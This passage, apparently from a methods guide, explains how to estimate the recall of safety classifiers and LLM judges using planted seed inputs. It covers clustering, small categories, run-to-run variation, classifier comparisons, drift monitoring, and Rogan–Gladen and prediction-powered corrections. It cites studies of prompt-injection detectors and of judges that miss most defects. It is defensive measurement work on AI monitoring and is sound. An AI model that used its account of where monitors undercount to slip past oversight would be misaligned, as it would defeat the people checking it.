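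The 0.5 in this example is an assumption, and testers need to estimate the correlation from their own results because published values vary. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation within a prompt was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much precision as 407 independent answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, but raised it by only a tenth on another.

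The correlation has to be calculated from the caught-or-missed verdicts, because the scores behind them can be misleading. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), scores for questions about the same paragraph had a correlation of almost zero, but the correlation was 0.064 after the scores were converted to verdicts with a threshold. Even that small correlation would give a design effect of about 4 in groups of 50.

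Putting an effective sample size into the Wilson formula is an approximation, and Kaur recommends statistical models that represent the clusters directly. Anglin's simulations suggest that the approximation works fairly well. With a true recall of 0.9, a correlation of about 0.1 and about 30 texts per person, intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Intervals that used the effective sample size, with a further correction for having few groups, contained it about 95% of the time. In the example of 20 prompts, that correction lowers the bottom of the interval from 0.76 to 0.75. The simulations used a correlation weaker than 0.5, so the approximation may be less accurate at 0.5.

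A bootstrap avoids the formula. The tester draws prompts at random from the original 20, with repeats allowed, keeps all the paraphrases of each one drawn, and recalculates the recovery rate. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the rate varies. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, resampled whole questions this way for a test with six versions of each question.

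Paraphrases are the most obvious clusters, but seeds can also form a cluster by sharing a template, a cipher, a host or an original in another language. Red-teamers who adjust each attempt after seeing the last result produce a cluster too. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

### Small categories

A test with enough samples overall may still give a very imprecise estimate of recall for a category with few samples. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, tested a detector that sorts retrieved documents into safe, suspicious and malicious to stop hidden instructions from reaching a chatbot. Its recall on 311 malicious records was 0.994, with an interval of 0.977 to 0.998. There were only six suspicious records, and it labelled one correctly, for a recall of 0.17 with an interval of 0.03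 to 0.56.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as a catch. The detector labelled four of the other five suspicious records as malicious, so only one passed as safe. If any warning counts, it caught five of the six, a recall of 0.83 with an interval from 0.44 to 0.97. Rai rightly treats the category as too small to support a strong claim.

Fifty seeds in a category give a rough estimate of its recovery rate. In the design from the previous section, the filter caught 35 of 50 requests about chemical and biological weapons. The interval for that rate is 0.56 to 0.81, so the filter could be missing 19% to 44% of such seeds. The weighted recovery rate of 94% has a margin of about 4 points, because weapons make up 1% of the assumed traffic and contribute almost nothing to its error. An operator who cares most about weapons should plant more weapons seeds, whatever their share of traffic.

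Small categories also produce false alarms when there are many of them. Suppose a tester plants ten seeds in each of 20 categories, and the classifier's true recovery rate is 90% in every category. The chance that at least one category scores 70% or less is about three in four. Before concluding that the classifier has a weakness in a low-scoring category, the tester should plant a new batch of seeds there and analyze the new results separately from the old ones.

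### Verdicts that change between runs

Some classifiers are language models whose output is partly random, so they may catch a seed on one run and miss it on the next. When Kaplan had a language model score the same 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Larger systems can vary more. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, reports 17 pairs of runs in which a chatbot answered the same 100 requests twice and a judge scored the answers. Between 0 and 28 verdicts flipped in each pair, but the overall rate changed by at most 7 points because flips in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

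If the filter screens each real input once, the test should measure the average chance of a catch on a single pass. Suppose a classifier always catches 80% of seeds and catches each of the other 20% on six runs out of ten. Its single-pass recovery rate is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 92%. A tester who ran every seed many times and took the majority verdict would report nearly 100%, which is higher than the rate in real use. Making the classifier less random for the test causes a similar problem. Miller advises against changing a model's randomness setting to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test.

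Repeated runs can narrow the interval, as long as the tester averages the verdicts for each seed and treats that average as one observation. In the example, running 200 seeds once gives a margin of about 3.8 points. Running each seed four times reduces it to 2.7, but no number of further runs can bring it below 2.2, because the estimate still depends on which seeds were chosen. If the verdicts rarely change between runs, repeating them barely narrows the interval.

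Counting 200 seeds run ten times as 2,000 seeds would be a serious mistake. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten verdicts from the same model on the same item carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts. Reports therefore need to give the numbers of seeds and runs separately. Kaur illustrates the problem with Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier chatbot. The card reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of responses was harmful.

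### Comparing two classifiers

An operator who wants to replace a classifier should run the old and new versions on the same seeds. Say the old one catches 180 of 200 and the new one 188. Their separate intervals, 0.85 to 0.93 and 0.90 to 0.97, overlap, which might suggest that the test cannot tell them apart. But the seeds that both caught, or both missed, have no bearing on which is better. What matters is the disagreements:

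| | New classifier catches | New classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier catches | 178 | 2 |
| Old classifier misses | 10 | 10 |

If the two classifiers were equally good, each of the 12 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would then occur about 4% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that the new classifier is better. The estimated improvement is 4 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 7. If the operator had tested each classifier on a separate set of 200 seeds, the interval would have run from about −1 to 9.

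Testers need to keep each classifier's verdict on every seed, because this calculation can't be done from the totals alone. If the old classifier had caught 12 seeds that the new one missed, and the new one had caught 20 that the old one missed, the totals would still be 180 and 188. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five if the two classifiers had equal recall.

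According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing and averaging over repeated runs together make it possible to detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments. This works because the same seeds tend to be easy or hard for different classifiers. For this reason, *Who Gets Named* warns against widening the interval with an ordinary design effect when every model has answered the same prompts. Clusters can still matter in a paired test. If all ten of the new classifier's extra catches were paraphrases of one prompt, the operator would have learned about only that prompt. Miller recommends calculating the difference for each seed, then allowing for correlation among the differences within each cluster.

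### Watching for change over time

Operators who plant seeds regularly can plot the results on a control chart, which factories use to notice when a process has gone wrong. Suppose an operator draws 100 new seeds a day from a large pool, and the classifier normally catches 90% of them. The standard deviation of the daily catch rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. The usual limits are three standard deviations on either side of the normal rate, at 0.81 and 0.99, and the operator investigates any day when the rate falls outside them. If nothing is wrong, that happens about once in 500 days.

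A limit that produces so few false alarms also often misses small declines. If the true rate falls to 0.85, the daily result drops below 0.81 on only about one day in ten. The chart detects larger declines much more reliably, and would signal a fall to 0.80 on 54% of days and a fall to 0.70 on 99%. Combining a week's results makes small declines easier to detect. With 700 seeds, the lower limit is about 0.87, and if the true rate were 0.85, the weekly rate would fall below that limit almost nine times out of ten.

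Many testers will prefer to send the same seeds every day, which changes the limits. A classifier with stable verdicts would catch the same 90 seeds each time, so a drop to 85 would clearly show that something had changed. It would not show that recall had fallen by 5 points across the whole pool, because five seeds are too few to measure the size of the change. If verdicts vary between runs, the operator can set the limits by testing the unchanged system repeatedly. Kaplan did this for language models and found that readings of an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

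Fixed seeds are useful because classifiers can change unintentionally. Kaplan notes that providers update models under unchanged names, so a filter built on another company's model may suddenly behave differently. Editing the instructions can also have unexpected effects. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a safety policy flipped about 3% to 4% of verdicts on clear-cut cases for three language models, and more for a fourth. On 100 fixed seeds that might be three or four flips, which an operator could see by comparing individual verdicts even if the number of seeds caught stayed the same.

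Fixed seeds cannot reveal a change in traffic. Suppose a new disguise appears in a tenth of harmful inputs, and the classifier catches only 20% of the inputs that have it. Native recall falls from 90% to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%, while the catch rate on the old seeds stays flat. Shang and colleagues' method responds to such changes because editors label a fresh sample of current mail each time. A tester using seeds can add a second set and keep refreshing it with recently confirmed cases. If the catch rate falls on the refreshed set but holds steady on the fixed set, the harmful inputs have probably changed rather than the classifier.

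## How does a recovery rate correct a count of harmful inputs?

The number of confirmed catches, *C*, equals native recall times the number of harmful inputs in the traffic. Dividing *C* by the recovery rate, which stands in for native recall, therefore estimates the total:

estimated total = confirmed catches / *R_s*

Dividing the number of catches by the recovery rate gives an estimate of the total number of harmful inputs. In the running example, 900 catches and a recovery rate of 90% give an estimate of 1,000. This estimate is right only if the classifier catches seeds at the same average rate as native positives, a condition known as equal detectability.

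### How uncertain the corrected count is

The 95% interval for 180 catches out of 200 runs from 0.85 to 0.93. Dividing 900 by the two ends, before rounding, gives 963 to 1,058. The same calculation for other results shows how quickly the interval widens as the recovery rate falls:

| Seeds caught, of 200 | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 947 | 925 to 989 |
| 180 | 1,000 | 963 to 1,058 |
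| 140 | 1,286 | 1,185 to 1,421 |
| 100 | 1,800 | 1,583 to 2,086 |
| 40 | 4,500 | 3,450 to 5,980 |

In the last row, 3,600 of the estimated 4,500 harmful inputs are ones that nobody has seen.

In relative terms, the number of misses is always much less certain than the total, because the number of catches is known and all the uncertainty is in the misses. In the main example, with 900 catches, the number of misses could be anywhere from 63 to 158. Closely related seeds increase the uncertainty. If the 200 seeds were ten paraphrases each of 20 prompts, with the correlation assumed in the previous section, the interval for the total would be about 935 to 1,180.

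These figures allow only for chance in the choice of seeds, but the number of catches can vary too. When two independent quantities are divided, the squares of their relative errors add up, to a good approximation:

(SE of total / total)² ≈ (SE of *C* / *C*)² + (SE of *R_s* / *R_s*)²

SE is the standard error. For *n* independent seeds, the relative error of *R_s* is √((1 − *R_s*) / (*n* × *R_s*)), or 2.4% here. The error of *C* depends on what the operator wants to estimate. For the number of harmful inputs in this particular million, the only chance involved is which of them the classifier happened to catch. That adds about 1%, for a combined error of 2.6% and a range of roughly 950 to 1,050. For the number expected in a typical million, the number that users happened to send also matters, so the relative error of *C* is 1 / √900, or 3.3%, and the range widens to about 920 to 1,080. Planting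 2,000 seeds would barely narrow this second range, since most of its error comes from *C*.

Operators should correct the count for each category separately where they can. In the 200-seed design described earlier, the recovery rates were 96% for self-harm, 92% for threats and hate, 94% for fraud and 70% for weapons. Suppose the 900 confirmed catches consist of 370, 310, 213 and 7 inputs in those categories. Dividing each count by its category's rate gives 385 + 337 + 227 + 10 = 959 harmful inputs. Dividing all 900 by the overall recovery rate of 88% gives 1,023, which is too high because weapons requests made up a quarter of the seeds but very little of the traffic.

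The catches and the recovery rate must also be measured at the same stage of the process. Suppose reviewers mistakenly reject 5% of correct flags and so confirm 855 of the 900 catches. If the operator counts every flagged seed as caught, the estimate is 855 / 0.9 = 950. If the seeds go through the same review, the reviewers confirm 171 of 200, and the estimate is 855 / 0.855 = 1,000.

### When nobody reviews the flags

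Sometimes an operator knows only how many inputs the classifier flagged, perhaps because there are too many to read or privacy rules forbid reading them. That count includes an unknown number of false alarms. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Machine-learning researchers also call it the adjusted count method, as in *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models for authoritarian leanings.

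Let *π* be the prevalence and *q* the flag rate, the share of all inputs that the classifier flags. Harmful inputs contribute *R_s* × *π* to the flag rate and harmless ones contribute *f* × (1 − *π*), so

*q* = *R_s* × *π* + *f* × (1 − *π*)

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *q* − *f* = *π* × (*R_s* − *f*), and therefore

*π* = (*q* − *f*) / (*R_s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the running example the classifier flags 1,200 inputs in a million and *f* is 300 / 999,000, so

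*π* = (0.0012 − 0.0003003) / (0.9 − 0.0003003) = 0.001

or 1,000 harmful inputs per million, as before.

The agreement is exact because the example supplies the true *f*. A real operator has to estimate it by running the classifier on inputs known to be harmless. Suppose the classifier flags three of 10,000 such inputs. The estimate of *f* is then 0.0003, which is almost exactly right, and the formula still gives 1,000 per million. But with only three false alarms, the exact 95% binomial interval for *f* runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000, and the corresponding prevalence estimates run from 1,265 per million down to 360. The operator would need about 670,000 harmless inputs to make the error from *f* as small as the error from the 200 seeds.

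Reviewing all 1,200 flags takes ten hours and removes the need to estimate *f*, because every false alarm in the traffic is among those flags and a reviewer can count them directly. A partial review also helps a great deal. If a reviewer reads a random 200 of the flags, which takes less than two hours, and confirms 150, precision is about 75% with a relative error of about 4%. Combined with the error in *R_s*, this gives a range of roughly 910 to 1,090 harmful inputs.

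*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a language model to find documented pregnancies in police reports of car crashes, follows this reasoning. According to the paper, when prevalence is near one in a thousand, a classifier that isn't nearly perfect on harmless cases produces more false positives than there are true cases, and the corrected count "becomes meaningless." The researchers therefore had every positive and borderline report checked. They applied the Rogan–Gladen formula only to the reports picked out by an initial search, 78% of which were genuine. This correction cannot recover cases that the initial search missed.

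The formula is much more reliable when harm is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in "skills," add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. Its detector flagged 26.1% of them. On 200 skills checked by hand, it caught 52 of 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones. After correction for these errors, the prevalence was 26.5%. The correction is tiny because the errors nearly cancel. In every 100 skills, the detector misses between four and five vulnerable ones and wrongly flags about four harmless ones. The estimate still has a margin of error of about five percentage points because the validation set is small, so a small correction doesn't mean the result is precise.

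### Pinterest's rule for switching the correction on

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. A language model labels a daily sample of posts, and its mistakes distort the estimate as a classifier's would. The paper shows that when violations are rare, false positives distort the estimate far more than misses do. If 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller has a recall of 90% and an *f* of 0.1%, the measured rate is 90% too high. If *f* were zero, the same recall would make it 10% too low.

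Their algebra also shows that the two kinds of error cancel when prevalence is *f* / (1 − *R* + *f*), where *R* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. In the running example, that is about 0.3%. The raw flag rate overstates the share of inputs that are harmful when prevalence is below this point and understates it when prevalence is above.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. As a rule of thumb, it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and people's labels approaches the smallest change it wants to be able to detect. In the running example, *f* is a quarter of the flag rate (0.03% against 0.12%), so the correction would apply under this rule.

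This rule applies the correction when the correction depends most heavily on *f*, so the correction helps only if the operator has measured *f* well. Dobi and colleagues recognise this and plan their validation samples around the number of harmless posts. They also recommend estimating both error rates on posts drawn in the same way as the daily sample, because widely seen or high-risk posts may be harder to label than those in a convenient test set.

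When violations are rare, label errors tend to push the estimate up, so Pinterest treats an unexpected rise as suspect. It runs the labeller on the same posts again and has experts review the positives that most affect the result, rather than all of them.

### Intervals and labelled samples

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how to attach an interval to the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Their subject is language models that mark chatbot answers as correct or incorrect, but the arithmetic is the same with "harmful" in place of "correct." Written for a seeded test, their formula for the variance (the square of the standard error) is

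variance ≈ [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *π*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *π*² × *R_s*(1 − *R_s*)/*m*₁] / (*R_s* − *f*)²

where *n* is the number of inputs screened, *m*₀ the number of known harmless inputs and *m*₁ the number of seeds. With a million inputs, 10,000 harmless ones and 200 seeds, the middle term accounts for about 95% of the variance. The seeds account for little more than 1%, so planting more of them would be a waste of effort.

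To calculate the interval, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of labelled items, and about two of each to the screened inputs. This makes the interval more reliable when there are few errors. In the running example, the interval is about 450 to 1,340 per million. It differs somewhat from the range of 360 to 1,265 because it handles the three false alarms differently and includes the other sources of error, but it is no more useful.

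They also derive the best way to divide a fixed number of labels. The ratio of harmless to harmful items should be about

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*q* − 1) × √(*f* / (1 − *R_s*))

which comes to 46 to one in the example. The operator's 10,000 harmless inputs and 200 seeds are already close to that, so the wide interval comes from having too few labels in total.

In simulations with a recall of 0.9 and an *f* of 0.3, intervals around the raw flag rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues then tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The corrected intervals contained the true result 95% to 99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

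An operator could also skip the classifier and use the same number of labels on a random sample of traffic. According to Lee and colleagues, if the classifier is right on 90% of both harmful and harmless inputs, correcting its output beats this plain labelling only when the prevalence is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven language models they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat plain labelling. Correction can do better with safety classifiers, which usually have a much lower *f*. In the running example, it gives about half the variance of plain labelling, although the plain-labelling estimate is very imprecise to begin with.

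### Prediction-powered inference

Several researchers prefer a newer method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), which corrects the classifier's average error without estimating recall or *f* at all. Someone labels a random sample of real traffic and compares the labels with the classifier's verdicts on the same items:

PPI estimate = flag rate in all traffic − (flag rate in the sample − harmful share of the sample)

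Suppose a classifier flags 12.0% of 100,000 forum comments. Moderators label a random 1,000 of them and find 105 harmful, while the classifier flags 125 of the same 1,000. The classifier overcounts by 20 in 1,000, or 2 percentage points, so the PPI estimate is 12.0% − 2.0% = 10.0%. The sample alone would give 10.5%, which is probably a little high because the classifier flagged a slightly larger share of the sample (12.5%) than of all the comments (12.0%).

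A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how far the estimate relies on the classifier:

PPI++ estimate = harmful share of the sample + *λ* × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the sample)

With *λ* = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with *λ* = 0 it uses only the labelled sample. The analyst chooses the *λ* that gives the smallest variance. In the forum example, *λ* = 0.6 gives an estimate of 10.2%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the classifier is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best *λ* does as well as any method can. The labels must come from a random sample of the data being measured. In their simulations with a recall of 0.6 and an *f* of 0.4, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the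 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to give much information.

Those judges were poor, however. In the Chatbot Arena test, their recall exceeded *f* by only 0.14 to 0.46. The difference is 0.9 in the running example, and with a classifier that good, the choice of method matters much less. By the published variance formulas, 10,000 random labels would give a margin of about 400 per million for PPI and about 360 for PPI++. Rogan–Gladen with 10,000 harmless inputs and 200 seeds has a margin of about 390. Reviewing every flag and dividing by *R_s* gives about 50. These last two margins depend on equal detectability, but PPI's does not.

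Planted seeds can't simply replace PPI's random sample. Suppose the tester pools 200 seeds and 200 blanks, and the classifier flags 180 of the seeds and none of the blanks. Half of the pool is harmful but the classifier flags only 45% of it, so it appears to undercount by 5 percentage points. Adding 5 points to the 0.12% flag rate on real inputs gives 51,200 harmful inputs per million, about fifty times the true number. The Rogan–Gladen estimator avoids this error because it uses separate flag rates for harmful and harmless items, so their proportions in the test set don't matter.

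Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulation that kept the share of correct answers at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed, but Rogan–Gladen was not, as long as the judge's error rates stayed the same. Fiedler showed in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) that PPI++ can be adapted to labels from a different source only by setting *λ* to 1 / (*R* − *f*), which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

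### Weak classifiers and negative estimates

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by *R_s* − *f*, so it works only if the classifier flags harmful inputs more often than harmless ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If the two rates are equal, the flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, small errors in the measured rates can change the estimate a lot. With a recovery rate of 12%, an *f* of 10% and a flag rate of 11%, the estimated prevalence is 50%. With a recovery rate of 13%, the estimate falls to 33%.

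Fiedler shows that halving the difference between recall and *f* doubles the bias caused by a given calibration error and quadruples the variance. Comparisons are especially prone to error. He used a language model to grade two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions, and corrected both scores with the same estimates of recall and *f*. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected scores put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The grading model was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the same error rates could not be right for both.

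An operator makes the same mistake by applying one recovery rate to two products whose users write differently. Suppose each product receives 1,000 harmful inputs, and the classifier catches 900 on one and 800 on the other. Dividing both counts by a recovery rate of 0.9 gives estimates of 1,000 and 889, so the second product appears to receive 11% fewer harmful inputs even though both receive the same number.

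The formula gives a negative answer whenever the flag rate is below the estimated false positive rate, *f*. A likely cause is estimating *f* from blanks that the tester designed to resemble harmful inputs. In the earlier 200-seed design, the filter flagged 7 of the 200 blanks. Using 7 / 200 as *f*, with a flag rate of 0.12%, gives minus 40,000 harmful inputs per million. The tester therefore has to estimate *f* from ordinary harmless traffic.

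Small samples can cause the same problem. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, measured how often language models recommend products that aren't in a store's catalogue, using another language model to check each recommendation. For one of the catalogues, films from MovieLens, the hand-labelled sample contained only three recommendations that were really missing from the catalogue. The corrected rates for that catalogue were negative for three of the four models, and Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as his main result.

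*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether reviewers of scientific papers made similar points, sets negative prevalence estimates to zero. This is reasonable, since a prevalence cannot be negative. But a zero means only that the flags are no more frequent than the expected false alarms, and an operator should not read it as evidence that there is no harm. The paper computes its intervals with a bootstrap of 10,000 repetitions, drawing new papers and new values of recall and *f* each time. Such an interval is more informative than the zero because its upper end shows how much harm is still consistent with the data.

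Researchers disagree about whether to put the corrected or the uncorrected rate first. *AuAu* reports corrected rates as its main results for tests with open-ended answers. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them, gives the uncorrected rate first, alongside a lower bound from violations that a program can verify. It uses the corrected rate to check how much the judge's errors might change the result. For rare harms, putting the uncorrected rate first seems safer, because a corrected rate on its own can hide a weak estimate of *f*.

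### A judge that caught about one defect in five

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, tried to correct a count from a system with very low recall. They studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judge scores each conversation, and an automatic gate decides whether it passes. The researchers generated test conversations of five to nine user turns and compared the gate's verdicts with a thorough human review of the transcripts.

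In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, such as the agent forgetting what was in the cart. The gate had caught two of them, so its recall was 22%, with an interval from 6% to 55%. In another batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged nothing. The running recall across batches was about 18%, which is the source of the "one in five" figure.

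Most of this failure was in the system around the judge. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate passed all of them. The gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and certain fixed checks, and ignored the judge's scores. The judge's scoring sheet also had no category for errors in carts or confirmations, so the judge filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice." The low recall therefore reflects the gate's performance and is weak evidence of how well the language model recognised defects.

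No correction works for the batch in which the gate flagged nothing. With a flag rate of zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is −*f*, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the true number of defects. The simple correction also fails, because zero divided by any positive recovery rate is zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate with no flags provides no information about the true rate without independent evidence from people.

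Seeds can provide some of that evidence if the recovery rate is above zero. Suppose a classifier catches 20% of both seeds and native positives, and in one month it has no confirmed catches other than seeds. If there had been 14 harmful inputs, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that there were at most 13. If the classifier catches no seeds either, there may be no useful upper limit on the number of harmful inputs.

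For gates that do flag something, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the true defect rate could be three to six times the reported one. They assume a gate that flags 10% of cases, a recall between 0.18 and 0.22, and an *f* between zero and 5%. The formula then gives a true rate of 29% to 56%. They rightly present this as an illustration, because nobody measured *f* and the recall figure is very uncertain. If *f* were 10%, the corrected rate would be zero. With *f* at zero, the recall interval from the nine problems would allow a true rate anywhere from 18% to more than 100%.

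The units don't match either, because the recall is a share of recurring problems, while the flag rate should be a share of individual turns or conversations. A gate that catches two problems out of nine might catch most of the affected conversations if those two are common, or hardly any if they are rare. The test conversations also contained unusually many of the situations that the gate handles worst, so Zhang and colleagues expect recall to be higher on ordinary orders, which would make the undercount smaller. They estimate that a proper correction would require people to label about 200 individual turns.

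## What must be true for the correction to be valid?

Dividing the confirmed catches by the recovery rate gives the right total only under certain conditions:

- The classifier catches seeds at the same average rate as native positives (equal detectability).
- Seeds and traffic pass through the same system, with the same threshold.
- The same definition of harm applies to both.
- Nobody has used the seeds to train or tune the classifier.
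- Reviewers have removed the false positives from the count.
- Neither the classifier nor the harmful traffic changes between the test and the period that the operator wants to measure.

### How large the error is

Let *N* be the true number of harmful inputs. On average the classifier catches *R_n* × *N* of them, and the operator divides that number by *R_s*. Therefore

estimated total / true total = *R_n* / *R_s*

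Suppose the classifier catches 90% of seeds but only 60% of native positives. With 900 confirmed catches, the operator calculates 900 / 0.9 and reports 1,000 harmful inputs, including 100 misses. There were actually 900 / 0.6 = 1,500 harmful inputs, including 600 misses, so the operator reported two-thirds of the true total but only a sixth of the true misses.

The number of seeds does not appear in the formula. At the same recovery rate, increasing the number of seeds from 200 to 20,000 would narrow the 95% interval for the total from 963–1,058 to 995–1,005, but the true total would still be 1,500.

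If seeds are easier to catch than native positives, the corrected total is too low, but it is still closer to the truth than the raw count of 900. If seeds are harder to catch, the corrected total is too high and can be further from the truth than the raw count. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful inputs, the raw count was 100 too low, but a recovery rate of 70% made the corrected total 286 too high. With those numbers, the corrected total is less accurate than the raw count whenever the recovery rate is below about 82%.

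Fiedler found something similar in simulations that used a judge to compare two models. When the judge was right about 65% of one model's answers and 80% of the other's, correcting both scores with the same error rates made the comparison more biased than leaving them uncorrected.

### When the test and the traffic differ

The classifier's set-up can change its recall even on identical inputs. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) tests language models as auditors of backtests, which try out a trading strategy on past market data. The main auditor found all 48 planted flaws when its instructions listed the kinds of flaw to look for. Without the list, it found 39 when the backtests were in prose and 35 when they were in code. Anyone who measured recovery with the list and then ran the auditor on code without it would divide the number of flaws found by 1 instead of 0.73, and the estimated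 total would be 27% too low.

The recall estimate can also be wrong if the replay uses a different threshold from the live filter. Suppose a tester replays 200 seeds at a threshold of 0.5, but the live filter blocks only inputs that score above 0.7. If 190 seeds score above 0.5 and ten of those score no higher than 0.7, the tester counts 190 catches, but the live filter would catch only 180.

The count and the recovery rate must also refer to the same kind of harm. Zhang and colleagues studied a coffee-ordering agent whose conversations were checked by an automatic gate. In one batch of 381 conversations, the gate marked 121 as failures, all because the agent had returned no reply. The gate's recall of 22% came from another batch and described recurring quality problems, such as forgotten carts. Dividing 121 by 0.22 gives 550, which is meaningless because the count and the recall refer to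 different problems.

Mismatches in safety testing are likely to be subtler. For example, the experts who chose the seeds may have left out borderline cases that the reviewers of live flags count as harmful. If 200 of the 900 confirmed catches are borderline, and the classifier catches only half of such cases, the true total is 700 / 0.9 + 200 / 0.5 ≈ 1,178, not 1,000.

Seeds that leaked into the classifier's training data raise the recovery rate. Suppose the classifier catches all 100 leaked seeds but only 80 of 100 new ones. The overall recovery rate is 90%, but 80% is a better guide to how the classifier handles text it has not seen. Using 80% raises the estimate from 1,000 harmful inputs to 1,125.

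Test items that are entirely new to the developers can be hard to find. The filter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* had a recall of 94.8% overall, but 85.8% on texts that were not duplicates and had no added wrapper. Even these texts were available during the filter's development, so its recall on new attacks could be lower still.

False positives inflate the estimate. If 900 of 1,200 flags are correct and recall is 0.9, dividing the correct flags by recall gives 1,000 harmful inputs, while dividing all the flags gives 1,333. Reviewing the flags removes most of this error, but if reviewers wrongly confirm 30 of the 300 false positives, the estimate is still 1,033.

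False alarms can also inflate the recovery rate. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested language-model judges on records of AI agents handling refunds and similar requests. Two hundred of the planted faults left the agent's final reply unchanged, and one judge was given nothing that could reveal them. That judge still flagged 34% to 76% of the records with these faults, depending on the type of fault, because it flagged the same replies when there was no fault. It flagged 13 of 17 fault-free replies about full-price refunds but none of 50 in another group, so its apparent recall depended on where the researchers had placed the faults. A judge that used the same model but was given each of the agent's steps flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 clean records.

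Such flags spoil the correction only if the hosts are unlike real traffic, and blanks in the same hosts show how common they are.

A change in recall after the test can produce a false trend. Suppose an operator measures a recovery rate of 90% in January, then raises the threshold in March, which cuts recall to 75%. Users send 1,000 harmful inputs in both months. In March the classifier catches 750, and the operator divides by the old rate to get 833. The operator then reports a 17% fall in harmful use, although harmful use did not change. Users can cause the same error by disguising harmful inputs in a new way that the classifier misses more often, even if the classifier stays the same.

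### Correcting each category separately

Equal detectability only has to hold on average. Each seed doesn't need a native positive that is equally hard to detect, so an operator can correct a seed set that has the wrong mix of categories.

Suppose 100 seeds ask for harmful help explicitly and another 100 ask indirectly, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. The classifier catches 98 of the explicit seeds and 82 of the indirect ones, for an overall recovery rate of 90%. Reviewers sort the 900 confirmed catches and find that 207 are explicit and 693 indirect. Dividing all 900 by the overall rate gives 1,000 harmful inputs, but dividing each group by its own rate gives

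207 / 0.98 + 693 / 0.82 ≈ 211 + 845 = 1,056

The overall rate was too high because explicit requests made up half of the seeds but only a fifth of the harmful traffic. Native recall was about 85%, and there were 156 misses instead of 100. The operator did not need to know the mix in advance, because it can be calculated from the two corrected counts.

Splitting the seeds makes each rate less precise. With 100 seeds in each group, the interval for the total runs from about 1,000 to 1,160, so sampling error could be larger than the adjustment of 56. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the indirect requests, so the tester should add seeds there first. Reviewers also have to sort the catches by the same criteria the tester used for the seeds. If they mistakenly put 100 of the indirect catches in the explicit group, the estimate drops to 1,036.

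Splitting the samples by category doesn't help if the seeds in a category are easier to catch than the native positives. If the classifier catches 60% of real indirect requests instead of 82%, there are 693 / 0.6 = 1,155 of them and 1,366 harmful inputs in all, but the operator's corrected figure is still 1,056.

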